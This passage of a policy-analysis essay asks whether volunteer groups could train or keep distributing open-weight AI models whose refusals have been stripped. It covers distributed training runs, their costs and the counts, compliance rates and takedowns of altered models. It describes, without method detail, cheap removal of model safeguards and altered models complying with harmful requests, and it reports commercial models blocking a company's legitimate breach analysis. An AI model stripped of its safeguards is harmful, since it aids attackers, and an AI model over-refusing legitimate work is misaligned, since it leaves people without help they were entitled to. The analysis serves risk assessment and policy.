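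If a group stays informal, someone has to rent the server and hold the donations in their own name. That person carries much of the legal risk but has the same vote as everyone else. If members vote to publish a model and the account holder refuses to upload it, the vote makes little difference.

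## Training a new model on pooled computers

A volunteer group that can agree on a plan still needs chips to train a model. If thousands of supporters could pool computers they already have, the group would need neither a data centre nor a company's weights. Companies could no longer end the supply of unrestricted models by keeping their own models private. Kryś and colleagues warned about this kind of network, which would have "no off-switch". Several teams have trained models over the internet, but a company was in charge of each team, and their models are far behind the leading ones.

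### Why chips need fast links

In the most common way of sharing the work, each machine holds its own copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. It then calculates an update, which is a small change to each of the model's weights. The machines average their updates before starting the next batch, so the copies stay identical.

Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. To send and receive one update, a machine has to move 2 × 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each. That takes about eight days at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could have only about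 600 million parameters.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, thousands of times more than a home connection. Ordinary training also depends on the machines staying on, because one failed chip can stall all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could swap in a spare each time, but nobody can do that when a volunteer switches off their computer.

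### Sending less, and less often

The simplest remedy is to let each machine train alone for many steps before it exchanges updates with the others. "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" describes one such method and reports that machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

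Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, including its position, instead of 32, so the updates shrank by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. The machines stored the changes they left out and added them to later updates. They also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in traffic to a factor of about 4,400. By the same rough arithmetic, the 5,000-year run would need a little over a year of data transfer.

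Both methods require each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. The start-up Pluralis Research instead divides the model into sections. Each machine holds one section, compresses its intermediate results about 100-fold, and passes them to a machine holding the next section. Dividing the model this way suits large models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between sections but quadruples the computing, so machines spend less of their time waiting for data.

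These savings reduce quality somewhat, partly because copies that train separately diverge. With DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a central cluster to reach the same result. Eight participants are a small basis for that estimate, but it suggests that each new member adds less as a network grows.

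### Four runs and the companies behind them

Prime Intellect, a start-up, organised INTELLECT-1, one of the first large runs. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 sites took part at once, with 112 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips between them. Only approved participants could join, and each site needed eight H100s, which few hobbyists have. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates. It is unclear how the company and the contributors divided the costs.

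INTELLECT-1's performance was mediocre. Lidin and colleagues measured its score at 32.7% on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained with about 40% more computing, scored 41.7%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favorably, about level with a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained with similar computing at around the same time.

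Another company, Nous Research, trained Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. It too chose who could contribute. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Those researchers were promoting a rival model, but anyone can repeat the test because the weights are public. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research presented the run as a demonstration that such training was possible, and said it would now train several new models with performance in mind.

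Pluralis came closest to using ordinary volunteers. After an earlier volunteer run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, it trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues, who work for the company, report that 330 outside machines contributed, with about 60 connected at any time. They joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times. At one point a large group left together, and training recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone stepping in. So this kind of training can withstand very high turnover among the people lending computers.

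It is less clear that the volunteers were hobbyists. They needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and a fast connection, which a serious gamer might have. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a home computer has, and 22% used a data-centre card. Many of the machines were probably professional workstations or rented servers.

Pluralis also did much of the work itself. It alone ran the first and last of the model's seven sections, and it kept four machines in each of the other five. In total, it ran 44 machines alongside about 60 from outside. The first and last sections had 30% of the pooled computing power. If the company's other machines were as fast as the ones in those two sections, it supplied more than half of the total.

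Pluralis also controlled admission. Its gatekeeper program checked each machine, assigned it to a section and issued a credential that soon expired. The company could remove a participant by declining to renew the credential. A government that wanted to stop the run would therefore have known to contact Pluralis.

The run processed text at 63% of a central cluster's rate per unit of computing power. Its final prediction error was slightly higher than that of a centrally trained reference model. However, the reference model used the same compression and was trained for less than half as long, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the compression reduced quality.

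Pluralis eventually wants to prevent any participant from obtaining the whole model, so that its value stays with the contributors. That would be nearly the opposite of an open-weight model. In this run, the company had machines in every section and saved the model's state every 500 steps, so it could have assembled the whole model.

### Covenant-72B

The largest completed run of this kind by December 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The company Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI work. The company had previously worked on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, and launched the Covenant-72B run in September 2025.

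Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and more expensive than H100s, could join without approval. Software tested whether each participant's update reduced the model's errors, used the best updates and paid participants accordingly. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 in each round. At one stage too few took part, so the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule. Participants exchanged their updates through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare, which could presumably have closed their accounts.

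Covenant-72B is by far the best of the four models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as much text, but it did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. However, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Covenant AI didn't publish its results until March 2026. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

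A month after publication, Covenant AI left the network. *'It is decentralization theatre'* (The Block, 2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a system that was supposed to have no one in charge. Unchained reported Dare's claim that Steeves had suspended the team's income from token payments. Steeves denied having the power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The token lost about 15% of its value that day, which would have reduced the pay of everyone on the network.

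Within days, Steeves launched a replacement called Teutonic, which started from a model with 0.9 billion parameters. TAO Daily, an enthusiasts' site, quoted a promise to train one with a trillion. The project has since released a 10-billion-parameter model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, but there is no sign of the trillion-parameter one. A new model was therefore still released after the organisation left, but it was about a seventh of the size of the previous one. The training software could replace any participant within minutes, but it did not help in a dispute over who controlled the money.

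### Larger runs in 2026

Other claims of larger distributed runs need careful reading. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines connected by the internet. The run demonstrated that training can proceed at that size, which takes much less computing than continuing until the model performs well.

A much bigger open project, Marin, is using donated chips instead. In August 2026 it began pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. The chips came from a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which gave 1 December as the expected end of pretraining. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the computing at about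 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 chips in total.

Marin shares its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it goes, and in that respect it is more open than any of the four distributed runs. But it is not a grassroots effort. It began at Stanford University, and its staff grew from one to ten in its first year at the non-profit Open Athena (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). One donor's gift is paying for about three times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B used in total. For a group that wants to pretrain a large model, finding one rich supporter looks easier than finding thousands of people with spare graphics cards.

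### What a run costs

If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 operations would take about 42,000 chip-hours and cost about $100,000. The table's estimates for the other runs use the same assumptions. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B are based on the standard approximation of six training operations per parameter per token.

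| Run | Computing (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 21,000 | $53,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 | $100,000 |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10^23 | 200,000 | $500,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 330,000 | $825,000 |
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 million | $4.7 million |
| Largest models of late 2025 | About 6 × 10^26 | 420 million | $1 billion |

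A popular volunteer group could afford the cheapest of these. Unstable Diffusion's backers pledged $56,177, slightly more than the computing for Pluralis-8B would cost. Covenant-72B would take about 15 campaigns of that size. The cost in the last row is about half of all the money ever pledged to technology projects on Kickstarter, and the models in that row are already a year old. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, a current one would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $5 billion at these prices.

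A leading company probably pays much less, because it uses newer chips and simpler arithmetic and doesn't pay retail rental prices. The *International AI Safety Report* put development costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The figures in the upper rows could also be too high for volunteers who already own their chips and pay only for electricity.

In other ways the table understates the cost. It covers one successful run and leaves out failed attempts, data preparation, later fine-tuning and the time chips sit idle waiting for others. At Pluralis's 63% efficiency, the $53,000 figure would rise to about $85,000. Test runs can be cheap, since Marin's small trial models used about 1% of the computing planned for the final one. But employing ten engineers for a year would cost far more than the computing for INTELLECT-1, so a volunteer group that can't find skilled people willing to work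 for nothing may run out of money before it rents any chips.

### Can pooled computing catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest distributed runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the day. But the computing used in distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used for the largest models was growing fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, it would close in five to five and a half years.

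Epoch AI did not expect that to happen this decade. It thought known techniques could be combined to train much larger models over the internet, but doubted that the networks could gather enough chips.

The runs of 2026 support that doubt. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and appeared some 15 months later, a roughly fivefold increase per year, which is no faster than the frontier. Continued growth of 20-fold a year would have required a run of about 10^25 FLOP by early 2027, and nothing close to that seems to be under way. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the earlier growth started from tiny experiments, which are much easier to scale up 20-fold.

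Chips themselves are not scarce. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them. To estimate how many of these chips a network could attract, Epoch looked at the two biggest pools of scattered computers so far.

Folding@home runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers. At its peak in 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A network that sustained this rate for 100 days could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is comparable to the amount used for GPT-4 and about one-thirtieth of the amount used for the largest models of late 2025.

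That comparison is generous because, as Kryś and colleagues note, Folding@home's 280,000 graphics processors were doing a very different kind of work, and their raw speed doesn't carry over to AI training. Protein simulations split into separate jobs, so a slow or missing computer delays only its own. The peak also came in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people were stuck at home and wanted to help find treatments. A training run needs that level of support for months after the excitement has passed. An AI model that refuses nothing seems very unlikely to inspire similar support. Pluralis, whose model was much less controversial, received requests from 612 internet addresses.

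The other comparison is the Bitcoin network. Epoch AI valued its equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so this is an estimate of how much money a scattered network can attract. Bitcoin miners expect to profit, and a group that gives away an unrestricted model has nothing comparable to offer. Folding@home is therefore the more relevant upper limit for volunteers, and Bitcoin for companies that pay in tokens.

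From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that distributed runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size at the time, and that the rapid growth could last another three to six years. That period looks too long. At 20-fold growth a year, runs would be 50 times larger in about 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. Either growth will slow or runs will reach their maximum size sooner than the forecast suggests, and both make it less likely that pooled computing will reach the frontier.

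### Scattered computers, ordinary companies

None of the four runs was a grassroots effort, because each time a company wrote the software, chose the model and either picked or paid the participants.

These companies also depend on investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the field had raised roughly $145 million by mid-2025, including $50 million by Nous Research, $43 million by Gensyn, $20 million by Prime Intellect and $7.6 million by Pluralis. In July 2026 Prime Intellect raised another $130 million from investors including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, taking its total above $150 million, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). The field has therefore raised at least $275 million, not counting anything the other companies have raised since mid-2025.

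The money has gone to a business that looks less and less like a volunteer network. Prime Intellect reports more than 6,000 customers and annualised revenue above $100 million. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* described it as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI computing, and gave its valuation as $1 billion. A firm with investors like these has a lot to lose from publishing a model that helps people build weapons, and regulators can easily locate it.

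Volunteers may still benefit from software the companies paid to develop. Pluralis has published its code, and Avraham and colleagues write that the two basic programs are enough to train a model without the company's gatekeeper and monitoring services. A grassroots group could use this software even if every start-up in the field failed. It would then have to guard against untrusted strangers itself, since Pluralis built the gatekeeper partly to keep out participants who might sabotage the model. A small group of friends could do without a gatekeeper but would have few chips.

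### Whether danger requires frontier computing

If a fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, pooled training may not have to catch up with the best models, because reaching that level takes less and less computing. Hall reports that one new design let Marin train 3.6 times as fast as its previous recipe on the same type of chip. Barnett cites a wide range of estimates, which imply that a run about the size of Covenant-72B could match the best models of late 2025 sometime between 2027 and 2032.

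This is the strongest argument for taking pooled training seriously, but Covenant-72B counts against the earlier dates. It roughly matched Llama 2 70B two years and eight months later, using a little over half as much computing. Even if the computing required fell only threefold each year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, it should have needed about a twentieth as much. Covenant AI fell short partly because it was testing a training method and used a conventional design. But companies also keep many of their best recipes and datasets secret, so volunteers can't assume they will benefit fully from more efficient training when everyone else does.

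A new model also has to be better than what people can already download. As long as companies keep releasing weights, people who want a capable unrestricted model have little reason to train one from scratch. If companies stopped, the last models they released would still be far stronger than Covenant-72B, and a community would need years of progress before its own models added any danger. Pooled pretraining matters most if governments have restricted both releases and large data centres for a long time. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules enforced through large data centres can't control models small enough to train over the internet.

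A community could more easily use pooled computers to improve the last good open-weight model than to replace it. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which scattered machines can do separately. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though the training method may be at fault rather than the scattered machines. The company went back to a central cluster to train INTELLECT-3, its larger successor.

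## Altering released models and keeping copies available

People who only alter models don't need pooled computers or a training budget. A more modest and more common claim about volunteer communities is that they can keep altering released models indefinitely, and that nobody can take back what they publish. There is good evidence that they can keep altering models as long as companies keep releasing them, but the evidence that nobody can take back what they publish is weaker than it appears.

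### Who makes them, and how many

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label unrestricted models, including some in Chinese or Japanese. It also collected everything published by 15 accounts already known for making such models. This produced 17,727 candidates, and 10a Labs used GPT-5 to filter out 30% of them as false matches. The rest were 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets.

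No human checked GPT-5's sorting, so it is unclear how many models it wrongly included or rejected. The search would also miss models whose names don't suggest they are unrestricted, and those shared only privately or on Chinese hosting sites. It counted upload pages, so two uploads of the same weights count as two models. The totals are enough to show that thousands of these models exist, but they are too rough for a difference of a few hundred to mean much.

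The 61% of producers who had published only one model made about 19% of the originals, while the other 400 or so averaged about seven each. The 61% figure probably overstates how quickly people lose interest, because about 40% of the producers first appeared in the last four and a half months of the data and had little time to publish a second model.

Many of those newcomers arrived after a developer released a tool in late 2025 that automated most of the work. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. None of October's models came from the tool, but 132 of November's did, more than half of that month's total.

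The tool accounts for most of the increase but probably not all of it. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, and people seemingly made the rest, about 155 a month, in other ways. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them. The comparison could also exaggerate the growth, because the survey included only models still online at the time of the search, and older models had had more time to disappear.

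If the tool's developer quit and nobody took over, output might fall to about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average. Losing a few busy producers would matter even less. The top 22 made 31% of all originals, so without them the recent rate would be about 233 a month. One person with the tool can also replace several others, since a single producer used it to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

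This is strong evidence that supply continues, in the narrow sense that new altered models keep appearing. Altering a model takes so little time that high turnover among the people doing it barely matters, as the earlier turnover calculation suggested. But the 338 new models a month do not each add a new capability.

### Do altered models answer more?

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested whether altered models behave as their labels claim. He found 8,608 upload pages from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. That total counts both originals and copies, and his search terms included "roleplay", which also appears on many ordinary models. The total therefore cannot be used to measure how much the supply grew between his survey and 10a Labs' survey.

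*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, illegal drugs and political disinformation. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, a figure from an earlier version of the paper, which gave 18.8% for the unaltered ones.

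Sokhansanj published a two-page correction in January 2026. A university catalogue's abstract of the original article still gives 80.0% and 19.2%, which is weak evidence that the correction did not change those headline figures. Both versions support the conclusion that the labels are mostly accurate.

The gap of about 60 percentage points is weaker evidence about danger, because the grading measured whether a model answered a request, not whether the answer would work. A few of the requests were "unsafe" only under Chinese law, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. Nearly all the requests were plain, without the tricks people use to get around refusals, so someone willing to rephrase them could probably get an unaltered model to answer more than 19.2%.

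The sample was also not random, because Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family. Most of the 20 altered models had no matching original among the five unaltered ones, and one of those five, from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of requests. The averages therefore don't measure how much altering changed any particular model.

Two of his other results matter more for the argument about catastrophic risk. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, and larger models were no more likely to refuse than smaller ones. If that continues to hold, making an unrestricted version of a more capable model will be no harder in principle, although it will take a bigger computer. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 in 2024.

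### Where the raw material comes from

Producers depend on a few companies' models. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for about 30% of the models in the 10a Labs data, Google's Gemma for roughly 10%, and models from the French company Mistral for about 9%.

People who alter released models can switch quickly from one company's models to another's, so they would hardly be affected if one company stopped publishing. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in spring 2025, and their share then settled at a little under half. 10a Labs thinks this reflects which models were available rather than a preference for Chinese ones. The individual accounts support that view. One of the busiest producers works mostly from Chinese models, while another bases 83% of its models on Western ones.

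Sokhansanj observed that, starting in mid-2023, the number of altered models tended to jump after major releases. Growth then slowed in 2025, which he linked to fewer notable new models. This is suggestive, but he could not separate that cause from others. Output also nearly quadrupled a few months later when an automated tool appeared, so ease of use can evidently matter as much as new releases.

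A company may be able to discourage alteration without withholding its weights. The share of altered models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. Or hobbyists may have found Phi less useful than its rivals. A better test would give the same people several models of similar quality and compare how well they could remove the refusals from each.

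### If companies stopped releasing weights

If every company stopped publishing weights in December 2026, the models already online would remain as capable as before. The best of them was about three months behind the leading closed models, so it would be about 15 months behind after a year and 27 after two.

Monthly uploads might not drop for some time, because many released models would still have few altered versions and people can alter the same model repeatedly in slightly different ways. Uploads could stay high even if the best altered model got no better. To tell whether a halt was working, people would have to test what the best altered models could do rather than count uploads.

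Volunteers could improve the old models a little. One common method is to train a small model on a larger one's answers, and volunteers could do this with closed models for as long as they could buy access to them. But a closed model that refuses questions about weapons provides no answers about weapons to train on, so improvement would probably be slowest in the areas that matter most for catastrophic risk.

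If a pooled pretraining run lagged by two years and eight months, as Covenant-72B did, it would match the open models of December 2026 in about August 2029. It would probably take longer, because today's leading open models are much larger than the one Covenant-72B matched.

A halt to new releases would keep the capabilities of open models from rising much, but more people would be able to run the old models as memory became cheaper. If a model released before the halt could already help someone build a biological weapon, the halt would come too late.

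A partial halt would achieve much less. If only Chinese companies stopped, the best open models would fall further behind for about three months, until new American ones overtook them. The lag would then settle at about six months if Amazon kept its current distance from the leaders. If only American companies stopped, the lag would not change, because the leading open model is Chinese.

### American and Chinese policy

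Neither country had cut off the supply by late 2026, since companies in both were still releasing capable models.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases. By the summer of 2026, the US government was considering a ban, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. *When guardrails go wrong*, an opinion piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accused closed-model companies of lobbying to hold back their open competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. All of these companies have a financial interest in the outcome, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models themselves.

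An American ban could stop Amazon and Google from publishing weights and could force Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, to take models down, but it could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing in China.

China's government has supported open models while controlling their output at home. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a stronger open-source ecosystem. Sokhansanj notes that the government also regulates access to unrestricted models on ModelScope, a large Chinese hosting site. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model that foreigners alter freely, although sharing the altered version inside China is harder. This could change quickly if Beijing decided that China's best models were too useful to its rivals.

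### Thousands of copies, three busy accounts

If the supply of new models did stop, continued access would depend largely on how long the old ones stayed available. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. That leaves an average of about two for each of the other models, and some probably have none.

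Redistributors seldom coordinate with the people whose models they copy, and only 24% of producers also redistribute. Three accounts published 52% of all the copies. The busiest published 36%, takes requests from the public, and has a page with about 3,000 discussions. For this reason, 10a Labs considers redistribution the bottleneck in the supply. Acting against a few of these accounts would affect more copies than doing the same to producers.

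The effect might not last, because others can take over the work. Sokhansanj says one of the best-known early redistributors, whose compressed models were once very popular, had become less active by 2025. By then another account was hosting 1,593 altered models, 18.5% of all those he found.

It is also unclear how much people rely on compressed copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1% of downloads to them, but he attributes 21.5% of all downloads to a single account that 10a Labs lists as the busiest publisher of compressed copies. The two figures are unlikely to both be right. The 10.1% is probably too low, because he inferred compression from labels that uploaders often leave out.

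### Does removing a model work?

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does not meaningfully reduce its availability. This is a reasonable inference from the number of copies, but the survey did not track any models after their removal.

One of the three busiest redistributors, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after data collection ended. 10a Labs says other people's copies of these models still exist elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 it looked for or found. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account.

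A proper test of the claim that removal fails would list the originals behind those 936 copies and check which were still available, on Hugging Face and elsewhere, a week, a month and six months after removal. It would also compare their downloads with those of similar models that were never removed. The claim would be much more convincing if nearly all the originals were still easy to find and their downloads had hardly changed.

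Extra copies protect a model best when their removals are unrelated. Suppose a model has an original and two copies, and each has an even chance of disappearing within a year. If the removals are independent, the chance that all three disappear is one in eight. But if all three are on Hugging Face and the company bans altered models, they could all disappear on the same day. The number of copies on one site is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would survive a change in that site's rules.

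Copies outside Hugging Face would limit the loss. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention a separate model library run by the makers of popular software for home users, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Many people also have the files on their own computers. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the models in his survey. This includes repeated downloads by the same people, but if only one in a thousand led to a file that someone kept, about 43,000 copies would remain on private computers. The top 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, so most of these copies would be of popular models, and an obscure model could easily disappear.

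A more basic weakness of removing altered models is that the company's original release stays online, so even if every altered version of a small model disappeared, someone could make a new one within hours. Removal achieves more when the model is so large that few people have the equipment to alter it.

But 10a Labs also has evidence that convenience affects how much people use these models. New applications built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began several months before the automated tool increased the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to the library for home users, which let a developer add a model with a single command. That library also helps explain why 30% of all the applications are built on one family of models, Dolphin.

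If easier access increased use, removing models should reduce it, so removal probably does more good than 10a Labs suggests, at least among people who would not search very hard. Few of them could use a commercial service instead. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace for running models online and found that only one of its 529 models was uncensored.

### What Hugging Face allows

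Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly ban models whose makers have only removed the refusals. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having their refusals removed in July 2026. That is roughly 0.2% of its more than 3 million models.

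In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Other altered models from the same account stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3. Several models that other people had openly marketed for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the rest.

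If the two versions of GLM-5.3 behave alike, the removal only took away a label, and the same capability is still available. A rule based on a model's stated purpose is fairly easy to apply, but people can avoid it just as easily by choosing a different name. The case still shows that Hugging Face is willing to act against some altered models, but it is poor evidence of how often, because the company may remove others without anyone noticing.

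Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder". The US Justice Department has since asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

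Nvidia would have a lot to lose if attackers used a model from its own site in a serious attack, so it might remove more altered models than Hugging Face does now. Huang's promise makes a complete ban less likely. Either way, one company's decision could affect most of the world's easily available unrestricted models, even though the community is supposedly leaderless.

### Should anyone host these models?

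The main argument against hosting is that it gives people without skill or patience models they could not easily make themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought offering the results to everyone was different. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. She also pointed out that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it.

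Defenders of hosting reply that an altered model has no purpose of its own. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Woodward himself agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws.

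Defenders of hosting gained a good example when Hugging Face used an open-weight model to respond to a July 2026 breach. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the company first asked leading commercial models to analyse its records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. The case supports open weights more than unrestricted models, because GLM-5.2 is an ordinary company release, but it does show that refusals can hinder a company responding to an attack.

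Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no limits. A security team might, for example, use a model that discusses malware freely but still refuses to help with biological weapons. This approach would meet many legitimate needs, but it would not satisfy people who object to companies setting any rules, and they could still alter the model further.

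Banning hosts from carrying altered versions of small models would achieve little, since these are easy to remake and seldom dangerous. A ban is much easier to justify for models that are both highly capable and too large for most people to alter, because each upload a host refuses is harder to replace. Hugging Face's policy would be more useful if it considered a model's tested capability as well as the uploader's description.

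### How much harm follows?

By November 2026, Hugging Face had uploads described as unrestricted versions of two very capable models, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Stokel-Walker reports that in September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and that, without its safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

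Evidence of damage is much harder to find. The best-known figure is that 25% of the applications in the 10a Labs survey were malicious. This measures what their developers seemed to intend, based on the code and its description. A program written to generate malware counts as malicious even if it doesn't work or nobody runs it.

Most of these programs seem to attract little attention. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of about seven each. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. But 110 of the applications mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a model without installing anything. One popular bot could matter more than hundreds of abandoned programs, and serious criminals have little reason to publish their code.

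Total demand also looks modest. The 43.1 million downloads in Sokhansanj's survey are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular version of Qwen with its safeguards intact. This comparison is little help in judging the risk of rare but severe misuse, because a single download could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Better evidence would have to come from actual crimes. Investigators could record whether an attacker used an altered model, an unaltered open-weight model or a closed one, and whether refusals hindered the attacker. If the model ran on a private computer, investigators will often be unable to tell. Seized computers are probably the best source, though investigators would learn more from them about careless criminals than about capable ones.

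## Groups that lasted and how they did it

Most volunteer projects lose their core developers within a few years, but some last much longer. An effort can reasonably count as an exception if no company, university or state controlled it at the start and it then kept releasing models, datasets, software or converted copies for at least two years.

Lasting two years is a low bar. If groups last two years on average and their risk of ending is constant, about 37% of them will pass (e^−1 ≈ 0.37). The test also counts the years after a group becomes a company and is no longer a grassroots effort, so it matters how long each group lasted before that.

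### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI had kept private. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the members' account of how they worked. The group had no formal membership, held nearly all its discussions in public, and let anyone join a project.

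On New Year's Day 2021 the volunteers published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. In March they released the GPT-Neo models, the larger of which had 2.7 billion parameters. They released GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022. Each was the largest model of its type that the public could download at the time.

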